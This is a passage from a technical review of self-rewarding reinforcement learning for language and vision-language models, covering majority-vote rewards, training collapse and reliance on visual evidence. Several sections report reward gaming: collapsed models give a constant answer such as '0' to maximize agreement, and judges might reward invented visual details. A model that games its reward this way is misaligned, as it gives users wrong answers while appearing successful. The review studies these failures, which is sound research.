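He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. The penalty can stop this process early, depending on which model it measures drift from. In the example, it measures drift from the latest policy, so the changes compound. *SIMIT* (2026) considers a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the original model and finds that repeating the exact update changes nothing after the first round. With that penalty, the probability of the right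 answer in the example would still drop from 30% to 15%, but it would stay there.

When a question has only two possible answers, the tipping point is one half. *Co-RL* (2026) describes the average change in the probability $p$ of the right answer as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\, G(p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G(p)$ has the same sign as $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A policy that is right 55% of the time drifts toward 100%, and one that is right 45% of the time drifts toward zero. A right answer at 45% will sometimes win the vote by chance, but it loses more often than it wins.

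With more than two possible answers, the result of the vote depends on how the errors are distributed. A right answer with 30% of the rollouts wins if seven wrong answers get 10% each, but a right answer with 40% loses if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer.

Confidence rewards strengthen existing preferences too. If the reward is the logarithm of a rollout's total probability and $\beta = 1$, the update squares every rollout's probability and then rescales, which doubles the log-odds between any two rollouts. The update uses the policy's own conclusion as new evidence and so counts it twice, as the observer did in the earlier example.

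Before any of these updates, the model's log-odds are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term. Training pushes this sum further from zero without changing its sign.

He et al. observed this on single questions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 math problems for 100 passes, using a confidence reward. On 22 problems, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was right, but it increased the model's confidence in that answer. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

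### Measuring the bias in the reward

Tan and colleagues use three measures to describe errors in self-assigned rewards. Let $r_i$ be the reward used in training and $r_i^*$ the correct one.

- *Reward error* is the average of $|r_i - r_i^*|$, as in the table above.
- *Coupling* is 1 minus the average of $|r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$, where $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that the policy's own rollouts would assign. A pure majority reward has a coupling of 1 by definition. In the ten-rollout example, an answer key has a coupling of only 0.1 with the policy's majority rule.
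- *Skew* is $U/O - p/(1-p)$, where $U$ is the average under-reward, $O$ is the average over-reward and $p$ is the share of rollouts that are right.

If reward errors were equally common for right and wrong rollouts, $U/O$ would equal $p/(1-p)$ and the skew would be zero. A negative skew indicates too much over-reward, meaning credit for wrong answers.

The skew can mislead when it is computed from a single question. In the example, $U$ is 0.3 and $O$ is 0.6, so $U/O$ is 0.5. Only 30% of the rollouts are right, so random errors would give a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The skew is therefore +0.07, which would indicate under-reward even though the vote rewards six wrong answers. Now suppose we pool this question with a second one, on which seven of ten rollouts agree on the right answer. The majority reward makes no errors on the second question, so $U/O$ is still 0.5. But half of the 20 rollouts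 are now right, so random errors would give a ratio of 1, and the skew becomes −0.5, which correctly indicates over-reward.

To find out which of these properties causes the damage, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards and corrupted them in controlled ways. They varied the error by flipping rewards at random, the skew by flipping rewards for right and wrong rollouts at different rates while keeping the total error fixed, and the coupling by tying rewards to the policy's current predictions.

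More error slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and high levels of error caused training to collapse. With the total error held constant, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Tight coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong. Errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than the same amount of independent error.

The same team then trained with ordinary majority voting and used the answer key to repair some of the rewards. Correcting over-rewards made a large difference:

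| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

The ten-rollout example suggests why. If we correct the over-rewards, the reward for the six wrong rollouts drops from 1 to 0. Every rollout then has the same reward, so the question no longer affects training. If we instead correct the under-rewards, the reward for the three right rollouts rises from 0 to 1, but the six wrong ones keep their reward. Both answers then have an advantage of +0.33, so training still reinforces the mistake.

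The comparison in the table is slightly uneven. When the majority answer is wrong, at least as many rollouts give it as give the right answer. Over-rewards therefore outnumber under-rewards, and correcting all the under-rewards fixes fewer errors than correcting all the over-rewards. The experiment that held total error constant is better evidence that over-reward is worse.

With no corrections, training on majority votes raised the model's accuracy on this arithmetic test from 41.5% to 57.4%, while training on true answers raised it to 93.2%. Training on majority votes also eliminated many right answers that the model used to give occasionally. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 89.2% of problems. This fell to 60.2% with majority votes but rose to 95.5% with true answers. To remedy this, Tan and colleagues propose taking the rewards from several models instead of one.

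### Agreement without an answer

So far, training has at worst made the model surer of a mistake it already tended to make. Longer training can produce something stranger.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using three sets of math problems, and tested it on problems from other competitions. On all three sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's, and early progress closely matched training on true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At the same time, the self-assigned reward jumped and the model's outputs moved far from the original model's.

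The outputs show how the reward could rise while accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes the reward, because the answers always agree.

The working can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority reward. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model came to answer "0" to every question. In a rollout from step 846, the model worked through a problem correctly, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. The vote counted only final answers, so the working had no effect on the reward.

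When a model collapses to a constant "0", its answer depends on neither the evidence nor a prior in the sense used here, since the model had no reason to expect "0" as the answer to a particular science question. Under the convergence proof, training would only strengthen each question's original majority answer, so questions with right majorities would stay right. In a collapse like this one, the majority answers themselves change, which breaks the proof's first condition.

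Training on other self-assigned rewards collapses in different ways. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five of them, tuning the settings for each. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the product of word probabilities led to overly short answers, while the two rewards that averaged over words led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings the team found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

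### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Training on majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority on a question outside the training set. The analysis of single questions doesn't explain this, because it implies that voting can only strengthen answers that were already common.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the unit to look at is the batch, meaning all the questions that contribute to one update. Every question pulls on the same parameters. If $g_i$ is the change to the parameters that question $i$ alone would produce, a batch of $B$ questions produces

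$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

A wrong vote changes $g_i$ for its own question, but at practical batch sizes, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on that question comes from the other questions in the batch.

What matters, then, is whether the errors from different wrong votes point in the same direction. If $B$ contributions each have length $s$ and the average cosine between them is $\rho$, their sum has length

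$$s\sqrt{B\,(1 + (B-1)\rho)}$$

The length grows only with the square root of $B$ when the directions are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but it eventually grows in proportion to $B$ when they have any shared direction.

Suppose a batch has 256 questions, each contribution has length 1, and the contributions from true answers have an average pairwise cosine of 0.022. Their sum has a length of about 41. If 77 of the questions have wrong votes and the resulting errors are unrelated, the errors sum to a length of about 9. If all 77 errors pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 77, nearly twice that of the sum from true answers.

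Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of 0.022 in Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the majority was right. On questions where the majority was wrong, the cosine between true-answer contributions was 0.0066. The errors from majority voting had average cosines of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within measurement precision.

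They also tested the explanation by corrupting true rewards in two ways. One flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about as many, but always for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so the errors followed a rule. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the reward moves the model in the same direction as true answers would. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because they are corrected for sampling noise.

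| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Most confident answer | 23.3% | 0.98 |

Random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the expected update by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. At 20%, the update shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps its direction, which is like lowering the learning rate. When the errors follow the rule based on length, the same error rate turns the update most of the way to a right angle from the true-answer direction. At 31%, these errors move the model away from the true-answer direction.

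This explains how a model can improve on a question even when its majority answer is wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority but some right rollouts. By a first-order estimate, the batch's update made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The effect also extended to test problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult ones that began with a wrong majority, 13 had a right one after 20 steps, about three times the rate expected from resampling the answers. Only three of 68 right majorities became wrong.

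Tan and colleagues' repair experiment fits this account. Correcting every over-reward removed the training signal from questions where the majority answer was wrong, so the model learned only from questions it already tended to get right. It still reached 96% on new problems.

### How close voting comes to true answers

Several comparisons show small gaps between training on majority votes and training on true answers. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems both ways. On the grade-school test GSM8K, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 89.8% with majority votes and to 87.3% with true answers. True answers gave higher accuracy on the harder MATH-500 (82.6% versus 79.8%) and on AMC competition problems (54.2% versus 49.1%).

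Learning to present an answer in the required format may account for some of a jump from 28% to 90% on grade-school math, which probably isn't all due to better reasoning. In the true-answer run that Wilson and colleagues describe, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Training on majority votes can also teach the format, because a response without a readable answer gets no reward.

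Other comparisons look much worse for voting. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.2% on three math tests before training, 51.6% after training on majority votes and 78.7% after training on true answers. But the training used the test questions themselves, so training on true answers showed the model the answers to the test, and the gap overstates the disadvantage of training on votes.

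In runs by Wilson and colleagues, 20 steps of training with majority voting raised the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from training with true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more reliably, as the analysis of single questions predicts.

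So the two accounts are compatible. Most of the benefit comes from sharpening, but because the model's parameters are shared across questions, training on questions where the majority answer is right can also correct its answers to questions where the majority is wrong.

The evidence that errors cancel is strong for a single update but weaker for a long run. Over nine steps early in training, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03. This is far below the 0.40 for updates based on true answers, but high enough for the errors to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

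The run was also short, at 26 steps of 256 questions each, or about 6,700 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so their model had trained on roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions when its accuracy peaked. The models and data differ, but the run in which errors canceled seems to end at about the point where a collapse might begin.

### What decides between gain and collapse

A model that starts with strong skills in the subject is more likely to gain. Rahman and colleagues tried majority voting on several Qwen and Llama models and found lasting improvement only in those that had been through extra pretraining on mathematics. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. Further training can change whether a model from a given family benefits from voting. One Llama model that had not benefited began to after the team gave it more mathematical pretraining and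 then trained it on worked solutions. Training on the solutions without the working didn't have this effect.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven models. They counted the steps of majority-vote training each model took before fewer than 1% of its rewards were right. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the count ranged from 14 to 195. Models with higher counts also gained more from training on true answers. The team presents the count as an efficient test that needs no labels, although checking whether a reward is right requires the true answer.

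The model's confidence has to match its correctness on individual questions, so good average accuracy isn't enough. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 difficult science questions. Majority voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. For the weaker model, higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy. The experiment involved no training, but it shows how often an agreement reward could favor the wrong answer on hard material. Consistent with this, Shafayat and colleagues found that training only on the easiest third of DAPO considerably delayed collapse. They could choose these problems without labels, by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

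The length of training and the supply of new questions also matter. In 600 steps of majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer in every rollout, so the advantages become zero and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the model can keep gaining reward by making its answers more uniform. Even when the team chose 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong, accuracy on other math tests improved.

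He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The small training sets are one exception. Another is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions and kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout its run. The experiments also used only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. A stronger model, whose majority answers are wrong less often, might train much longer before collapsing.

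A developer with a few labeled problems can stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with its answers and found that accuracy on those problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests. They also prevented collapse by taking all the majority votes from the original model before training began, and final accuracy was comparable to that from continually updated votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, votes from the original model delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for votes from the current policy. Both findings can hold, because smaller updates in roughly the right direction may still reach a good result over a longer run.

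Nearly all these experiments use math or science problems in text, where mistakes tend to be specific to each question. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many questions. A prior that overrides the evidence could produce such errors. For example, if a model tends to give an object's usual number of parts whatever the image shows, its wrong votes on thousands of unusual images may all push the parameters in the same direction, and a larger batch would not cancel out the errors.

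## When training teaches a model to discount what it observes

Training on a majority vote can strengthen a model's reliance on either its prior or the evidence, depending on which of them made the winning answer the most common. A small calculation shows when each happens, and why questions that need no evidence can change the result.

### Which side the vote strengthens

Take again the invented question with two possible answers, where the prior favors the wrong one and the image favors the right one. Let $s$ be the model's log-odds for the correct answer, and add a coefficient $a$ on the prior to the earlier weighting equation:

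$$s = a\,\pi_0 + \beta e$$

As before, the prior $\pi_0$ is −2 and the evidence $e$ is +3. If $a$ and the evidence weight $\beta$ are both 1, the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ = 73%. If $a$ stays at 1 but $\beta$ drops to 0.5, then $s$ is −0.5 and $p$ falls to 38%.

With enough rollouts, the more probable answer wins the vote. The average reward $R$ is then $p$ if the correct answer leads and $1-p$ if it trails. Holding the winner fixed, the gradients of the average reward are

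$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \beta} = \pm\, p(1-p)\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial a} = \pm\, p(1-p)\,\pi_0$$

with plus signs if the correct answer leads and minus signs if it trails. Training increases a quantity with a positive gradient and decreases one with a negative gradient.

| Evidence weight | Probability of the correct answer | Gradient on evidence weight | Gradient on prior coefficient |
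|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | +0.59 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 38% | −0.71 | +0.47 |

Both rows have the same question and image, but training pushes the model in opposite directions. After a step of 0.1 times the gradient, the probability of the correct answer rises from 73% to 78% in the first row and falls from 38% to 31% in the second. The direction changes at an evidence weight of two-thirds, where the image and the prior contribute equally. Grading against an answer key would reverse both gradient signs in the second row. GRPO's normalization would change the size of the gradients but not their signs.

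With only nine rollouts, an answer with a 38% probability wins the vote about 22% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the error that occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More training samples may not remove the second kind of error.

Most images agree with expectations, and training on questions about them raises both the evidence weight and the prior coefficient. Suppose the model with an evidence weight of 0.5 trains on the question above and on ten ordinary ones, where the prior is +2 and the evidence is +3. Over all 11 questions, the gradients sum to +0.15 for the evidence weight and +1.04 for the prior coefficient. The evidence weight grows slightly, but the prior coefficient grows so much faster that the model becomes more likely to get the conflicting question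 wrong. If training used an answer key instead, the sums would be +1.56 for the evidence weight and +0.10 for the prior coefficient.

Real models don't have a separate parameter for each of these quantities. Training changes many shared parameters at once, and may also change how much information the model extracts from an image. Barua and colleagues found that the weights a model gives its prior and its evidence are fairly stable within a type of question, but nobody seems to have tested whether self-rewarding training shifts them as this calculation predicts.

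### Questions that need no evidence

Some training questions, such as those that ask only for a remembered fact, come with no useful evidence. The evidence term is then zero, so training on them has no direct effect on the evidence weight. It does raise the prior coefficient, because the prior alone decides the vote. With a prior of −2, the gradient on that coefficient is +0.21.

Practice on these questions can affect how a model answers others. A model with an evidence weight of 0.9 gets the conflicting question right 67% of the time. If practice without evidence raises its prior coefficient from 1 to 1.5, its accuracy falls to 43%. The correct answer then loses the vote, so further training on the conflicting question lowers the evidence weight too.

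Experiments on factual recall support the first step of this argument, that training without evidence can strengthen what a model already expects. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made stored facts easier for models to recall, even for test questions that shared no facts with the training data. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect for false beliefs: recall of false statements that training had reinforced rose by an average of 4.83%. The effect was strongest for statements from the hardest training questions, and it occurred even when the model later retracted the statement in its reasoning. Stronger recall does not necessarily mean that a model gives less weight to a document it is reading.

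Some developers want a model to discount what it reads. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) studies models that retrieve passages before answering. Its method gets a model's answer to the question alone, then trains the model to keep that answer when it is shown a misleading passage. It also trains the model to use helpful passages, so that the model relies on its prior selectively.

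### Agreement training on images

If voting widens an existing lead, it should help where a vision-language model is strong and hurt where the model is weak, but the evidence for this is mixed.

In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Heakl, Choi and colleagues asked people to check the answers that such methods use as training targets. On 500 questions that models had generated from images, 24% of majority-vote answers and 18% of a model judge's answers were wrong. One agreement-based method, EvoLMM, raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on ScienceQA from 79.4% to 83.0% but lowered its score on OK-VQA from 40.8% to 38.0%. Heakl and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's starting strength. In an 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose slightly. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge as well as attention to the picture, so a lower score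 doesn't show that the model relied less on the image.

Wu and colleagues report a less consistent pattern on the visual math test MathVision. Majority voting lowered the accuracy of both the weakest model they tested, Qwen2-VL-2B (from 12.8% to 9.6%), and the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B (from 53.0% to 51.7%). Of the other five models, four improved by 1.6 to 2.5 points and one by 0.4. Here too, average accuracy seems to be a poor guide to whether voting will help.

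Scores can also improve without visual learning. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,131 answers that a scorer marked wrong before agreement training and right afterward. In 72.3% of cases, the original response already contained the right answer, and training only changed its form, for example from "A car" to "Car". Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.36 points, but the share of responses that contained the right answer fell by 0.41 points.

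The same team looked for the source of the errors by removing inputs from a model that had not yet had this training. For 6,400 of its responses, they measured how much less likely each became without the image or without the question. Among the wrong responses, 69.0% lacked a sustained dependence on at least one of the two. Agreement among such responses would reinforce answers that never depended on the image. But the figure includes responses that lacked dependence only on the question, so it overstates how often the model neglected the image.

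### What a text-only reward cannot distinguish

The theorem about text-only rewards in *Evidence-RL* rests on an argument with four steps. Let $Q$ be the question, $Y$ the response and $S$ the reward:

1. A judge that reads only text bases $S$ on $Q$ and $Y$.
2. Once $Q$ and $Y$ are fixed, knowing the image would not help anyone predict $S$.
3. The relevant visual evidence is part of the image, so knowing that evidence would not help either.
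4. If two policies respond identically to every image, but one looks and the other guesses, they earn the same average reward. Training on that reward therefore has no reason to prefer the policy that looks.

The fourth step holds only if the two policies give the same answer on every image. If the data include a rickshaw with three tires, a policy that guesses "two" and a policy that looks at the image will give different answers. Grading against an answer key will then reward looking, but grading by a text-only judge still won't, because the judge can't see the picture.

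The argument also allows a text-only judge to rank responses that reach the same final answer through different reasoning. Of the two rollouts about the car's wheels, a judge that prefers specific visual details would choose the one that included them, even though it can't see the car. This preference helps as long as the policy usually has to look at the car to write such details. But the judge would reward invented details just as highly, so training could teach the policy to invent them.

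Showing the judge the image does not completely solve the problem. Suppose the same question is asked about a picture of three tires and a picture of two. The prior log-odds for "three" are −2, and the pictures contribute +3 and −3, respectively. A judge that weighs the image properly gives "three" a 73% chance of being correct for the first picture and 1% for the second. With an image weight of 0.1, these become 15% and 9%, while a blind judge gives 12% for both. The theorem does not strictly apply to the judge with a weight of 0.1, but that judge's rewards are almost as uninformative as the blind judge's. The models in *Verification Mirage* could see the medical images and still accepted most of their own wrong answers.

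The positive half of the argument has less support. *Evidence-RL* proposes a reward that tests whether an answer depends on part of the image, and proves that this reward adds information about grounding. But the proof assumes that the test is informative about grounding, which only experiments can establish.

A more practical limitation of correctness rewards is that the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward, even if it used the evidence in only some of them. In one *Evidence-RL* diagnostic, on tasks that depend heavily on visual evidence, about 95% of groups had identical correctness rewards.

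### A video model that became indifferent to frame order

Training can reduce a model's use of evidence even when the model does not grade itself. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Zekun Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. An answer key determined 90% of the reward, and correct formatting determined the other 10%.

To measure reliance on the video, Xu used 640 separate multiple-choice questions about the order or progression of events, each with five options. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Through about step 16 of training, 75–78% of its answers were the same both times. That share rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, then leveled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed produced almost the same curve.

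Xu describes the early model as genuinely sensitive to the video. That seems generous, because three-quarters of its answers already stayed the same after shuffling, compared with about 20% for a model that guessed at random on the shuffled version.

Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The table shows the results late in training. The last two columns are calculated from the others by subtraction.

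| Penalty | Answers unchanged | Accuracy | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The penalty made answers depend more on frame order, but accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed that inflation. The share of answers that were both correct and sensitive to order did rise from 4% to 17%, but at the higher penalty, about two-thirds of the answers that changed had been wrong on the original video.

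Some of the lost accuracy may also be a direct result of the reward formula. Without a penalty, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1. If the model would still answer correctly after shuffling, a penalty of 1 reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0, and a penalty of 2 reduces it to −1. In both cases, a wrong answer then earns more than a correct one.

Shuffling the frames also may not change the correct answer. If a question asks what a man did after opening a box, a careful viewer might work out the original order from the shuffled frames, or find the answer in a single frame. An unchanged answer can therefore come from guessing, static details or good inference. The penalty used the same shuffling as the test, so a lower score partly reflects training on the measure itself.

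The timing of the penalty seemed to matter. Xu took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty of 1. The unchanged share fell to 0.60 when the penalty started before the jump and to 0.74–0.78 when it started during the jump. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty started afterward.

This suggests that the shortcut is easier to prevent than to remove, but an early penalty did not reliably prevent it. In another run, which applied the same penalty from the first step, the unchanged share still rose to about 0.89 before it fell to 0.67. A late penalty might also have worked better with more than 50 steps. Each timing result comes from a single run of one model.

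In the two-answer calculation, grading against an answer key can also strengthen the prior, because the prior gives the right answer to many ordinary questions. A correctness reward raises the evidence weight most on questions where the prior is wrong and the model has enough evidence to correct it. Whether training teaches a model to rely on what it observes may therefore depend mainly on which questions the training includes.

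### Tasks that require looking

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested how much a model learns from its training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with an answer key, varied what accompanied each problem, and tested every version with and without the real images. The untrained model scored 17.5% with images and 6.8% without.

| Shown during training | Gain with test images | Gain without test images |
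|---|---|---|
| Real image | +23.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Text caption | +17.1 points | +3.7 points |
| No image | +13.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Gray rectangle | +12.5 points | +3.2 points |

Training without images produced more than half of the gain. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray rectangles instead of images produced 78% of it. Better formatting doesn't fully explain this, because the 3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on questions where its original answers were already readable. All four versions needed the images at test time to do well. Testing a trained model without images can therefore show that it uses them, but not that training taught it to.

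Ye and colleagues tested visual skill separately with pairs of plots. Both plots in a pair came with the same question, such as what a named point's coordinate is, but the correct answers differed. A model had to answer both correctly, so one that gave the same answer regardless of the image would score zero. Training on real geometry images raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on named-point questions by only 1.8 points.

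This skill got worse in two longer runs of 400 steps. Geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%, while the score on named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also used different data and a different reward from the shorter ones, and they trained the vision component, so the length of training may not be the only cause.

Models trained on gray rectangles tended to develop the same errors. Three separate runs each produced a model that failed 45 to 51 pairs the original model had solved. All three models got the same 40 individual plots from these pairs wrong, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer, often the correct number with its sign reversed. Wilson and colleagues' account of majority voting depends on errors being unrelated, which these did not appear to be.

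From these results, Ye and colleagues derive a rule for choosing training tasks: the correct answer should require the visual evidence, and the task should be learnable. They check the first condition by comparing a model's success rate with and without the image. The second requires some variation in reward. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of five rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

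$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 but 23% when $p$ is 0.05, so a task that requires the image but is nearly impossible would teach little.

They then built plots that met both conditions. For one question, the answer is the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in its twin, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Without the image, the original 7-billion-parameter model answered these training questions correctly only 0.3% of the time.

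After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model's accuracy on plots denser than those in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison at step 30 across four random seeds, replacing the training images with gray rectangles removed essentially all of the gain. The larger model also improved at finding named points, which it had not practiced. The vision component stayed fixed in these runs, so the improvement came from how the language component used the same visual input.

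The most direct test of the rule kept the images but added captions from which the model could read the answer. The model earned almost the maximum reward in training, but when tested on images alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when trained without captions. A model can therefore fail to learn to use available evidence well if another source makes that evidence unnecessary.

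Only some training questions need to meet the conditions. After 30 steps, training only on ordinary questions lowered accuracy on the densest plots by 1.0 point. Replacing one-third of those questions with the constructed ones raised it by 27.5 points, and replacing all of them raised it by 33.0. Full replacement lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, but with the one-third mixture it was 51.9%. Each mixture had only one run, and the constructed tasks were all coordinate plots, so the best share for natural images could be quite different.

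Ye and colleagues used exact answers as rewards. If the model graded itself instead, using questions that require the evidence might not be enough to keep it from learning to discount that evidence. In the two-answer example, the conflicting question requires the image, but the majority vote still lowers the evidence weight when most answers follow the prior. This risk might be lower in the coordinate task because wrong answers can split the vote among many numbers, unless most of them share a mistake such as a reversed sign.

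### Long reasoning and attention to the image

A model may also use an image less as its reasoning grows longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three vision-language reasoning models at different points and had them answer immediately. With more reasoning, accuracy rose at first, then leveled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

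Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the mistakes that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after reasoning in full. About 55% were perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were logic errors. In most of the perception errors, the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped at some earlier point. This measure is loose, as they acknowledge, because several stopping points give the model several chances to be right.

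In one plotted example, the share of attention on the image fell to almost nothing as the reasoning continued. Some decline is expected, because the image stays the same size while the text competing for attention grows. Better evidence that the model forgets the image is that showing it again at intervals restored attention and improved final accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Forgetting the image therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but probably not most.

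Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, describe a reinforcement-trained model that answered a question correctly without the image. With the image, its reasoning was more confused and its answer was wrong. This is a single case, and neither it nor the attention result shows that training caused the problem. Training also does not always lengthen reasoning. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision-language models reasoned more briefly as their accuracy improved.

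### Before and after self-rewarding training

No published study seems to have measured how much a model relies on its evidence before and after training on purely self-assigned rewards. The prediction that such training can make a model rely more on its prior and less on its evidence is therefore based on the calculation above and on indirect results.

The closest comparison is *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which asks a model to describe an image, reason and answer a question. The model then tries to answer again from its description alone, and the description earns a reward if the second answer is correct. The model helps evaluate its own description, but an answer key decides whether each answer is right, so the reward is only partly self-assigned.

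Li and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right answer even though its description did not contain enough information to support that answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they report an average rate of 9.8% with the self-reward and 10.1% without it, but a simple average of their seven test scores gives 8.7% for both. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report 9.4% with the self-reward and 10.4% without it. These are small differences between two trained models, and the researchers do not give the rate before training.

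They do give before-and-after results on ViLP, which includes some questions a model can answer from expectation and others that require the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.1% before training, 51.3% after training with the answer key alone, and 52.6% with the self-reward added. Most of the improvement therefore came without self-grading. Xu's video model also trained on an answer key but became less sensitive to its input, so an external reward can apparently make a model either more or less sensitive to what it observes.

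A reward can also depend on the image without using human labels. *SSL4RL* (2025) trains vision-language models on visual tasks whose answers come from the image itself. In one example, the original model gave a typical color for a chandelier, while the trained model located the chandelier and reported its actual color.

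## How to measure the weight a model gives to evidence

Researchers would have to measure a model before and after self-rewarding training to find out whether the training makes it discount its evidence, and accuracy is a poor measure for this. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four open vision-language models 2,000 questions about photographs, each with a retrieved document. When the document was correct, all four models scored between 92.5% and 94.2%. They then replaced it with a document that gave a wrong answer, such as a caption naming a different animal. One model, InternVL3, abandoned 35% of its correct answers for the document's claim, and the smallest model abandoned 71%, even though their original scores were nearly the same. The accuracy of a closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 96.8% to 60.2% on 500 of the questions.

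A model can also be right by guessing, or wrong despite weighing its evidence correctly, as with the blurred picture of the rickshaw. The training reward is no better a guide. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on their constructed plots, its reward passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but its accuracy at finding the right point in new plots kept rising until step 75.

### A test for successive checkpoints

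A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Researchers could apply the cue-conflict method to a series of checkpoints as follows:

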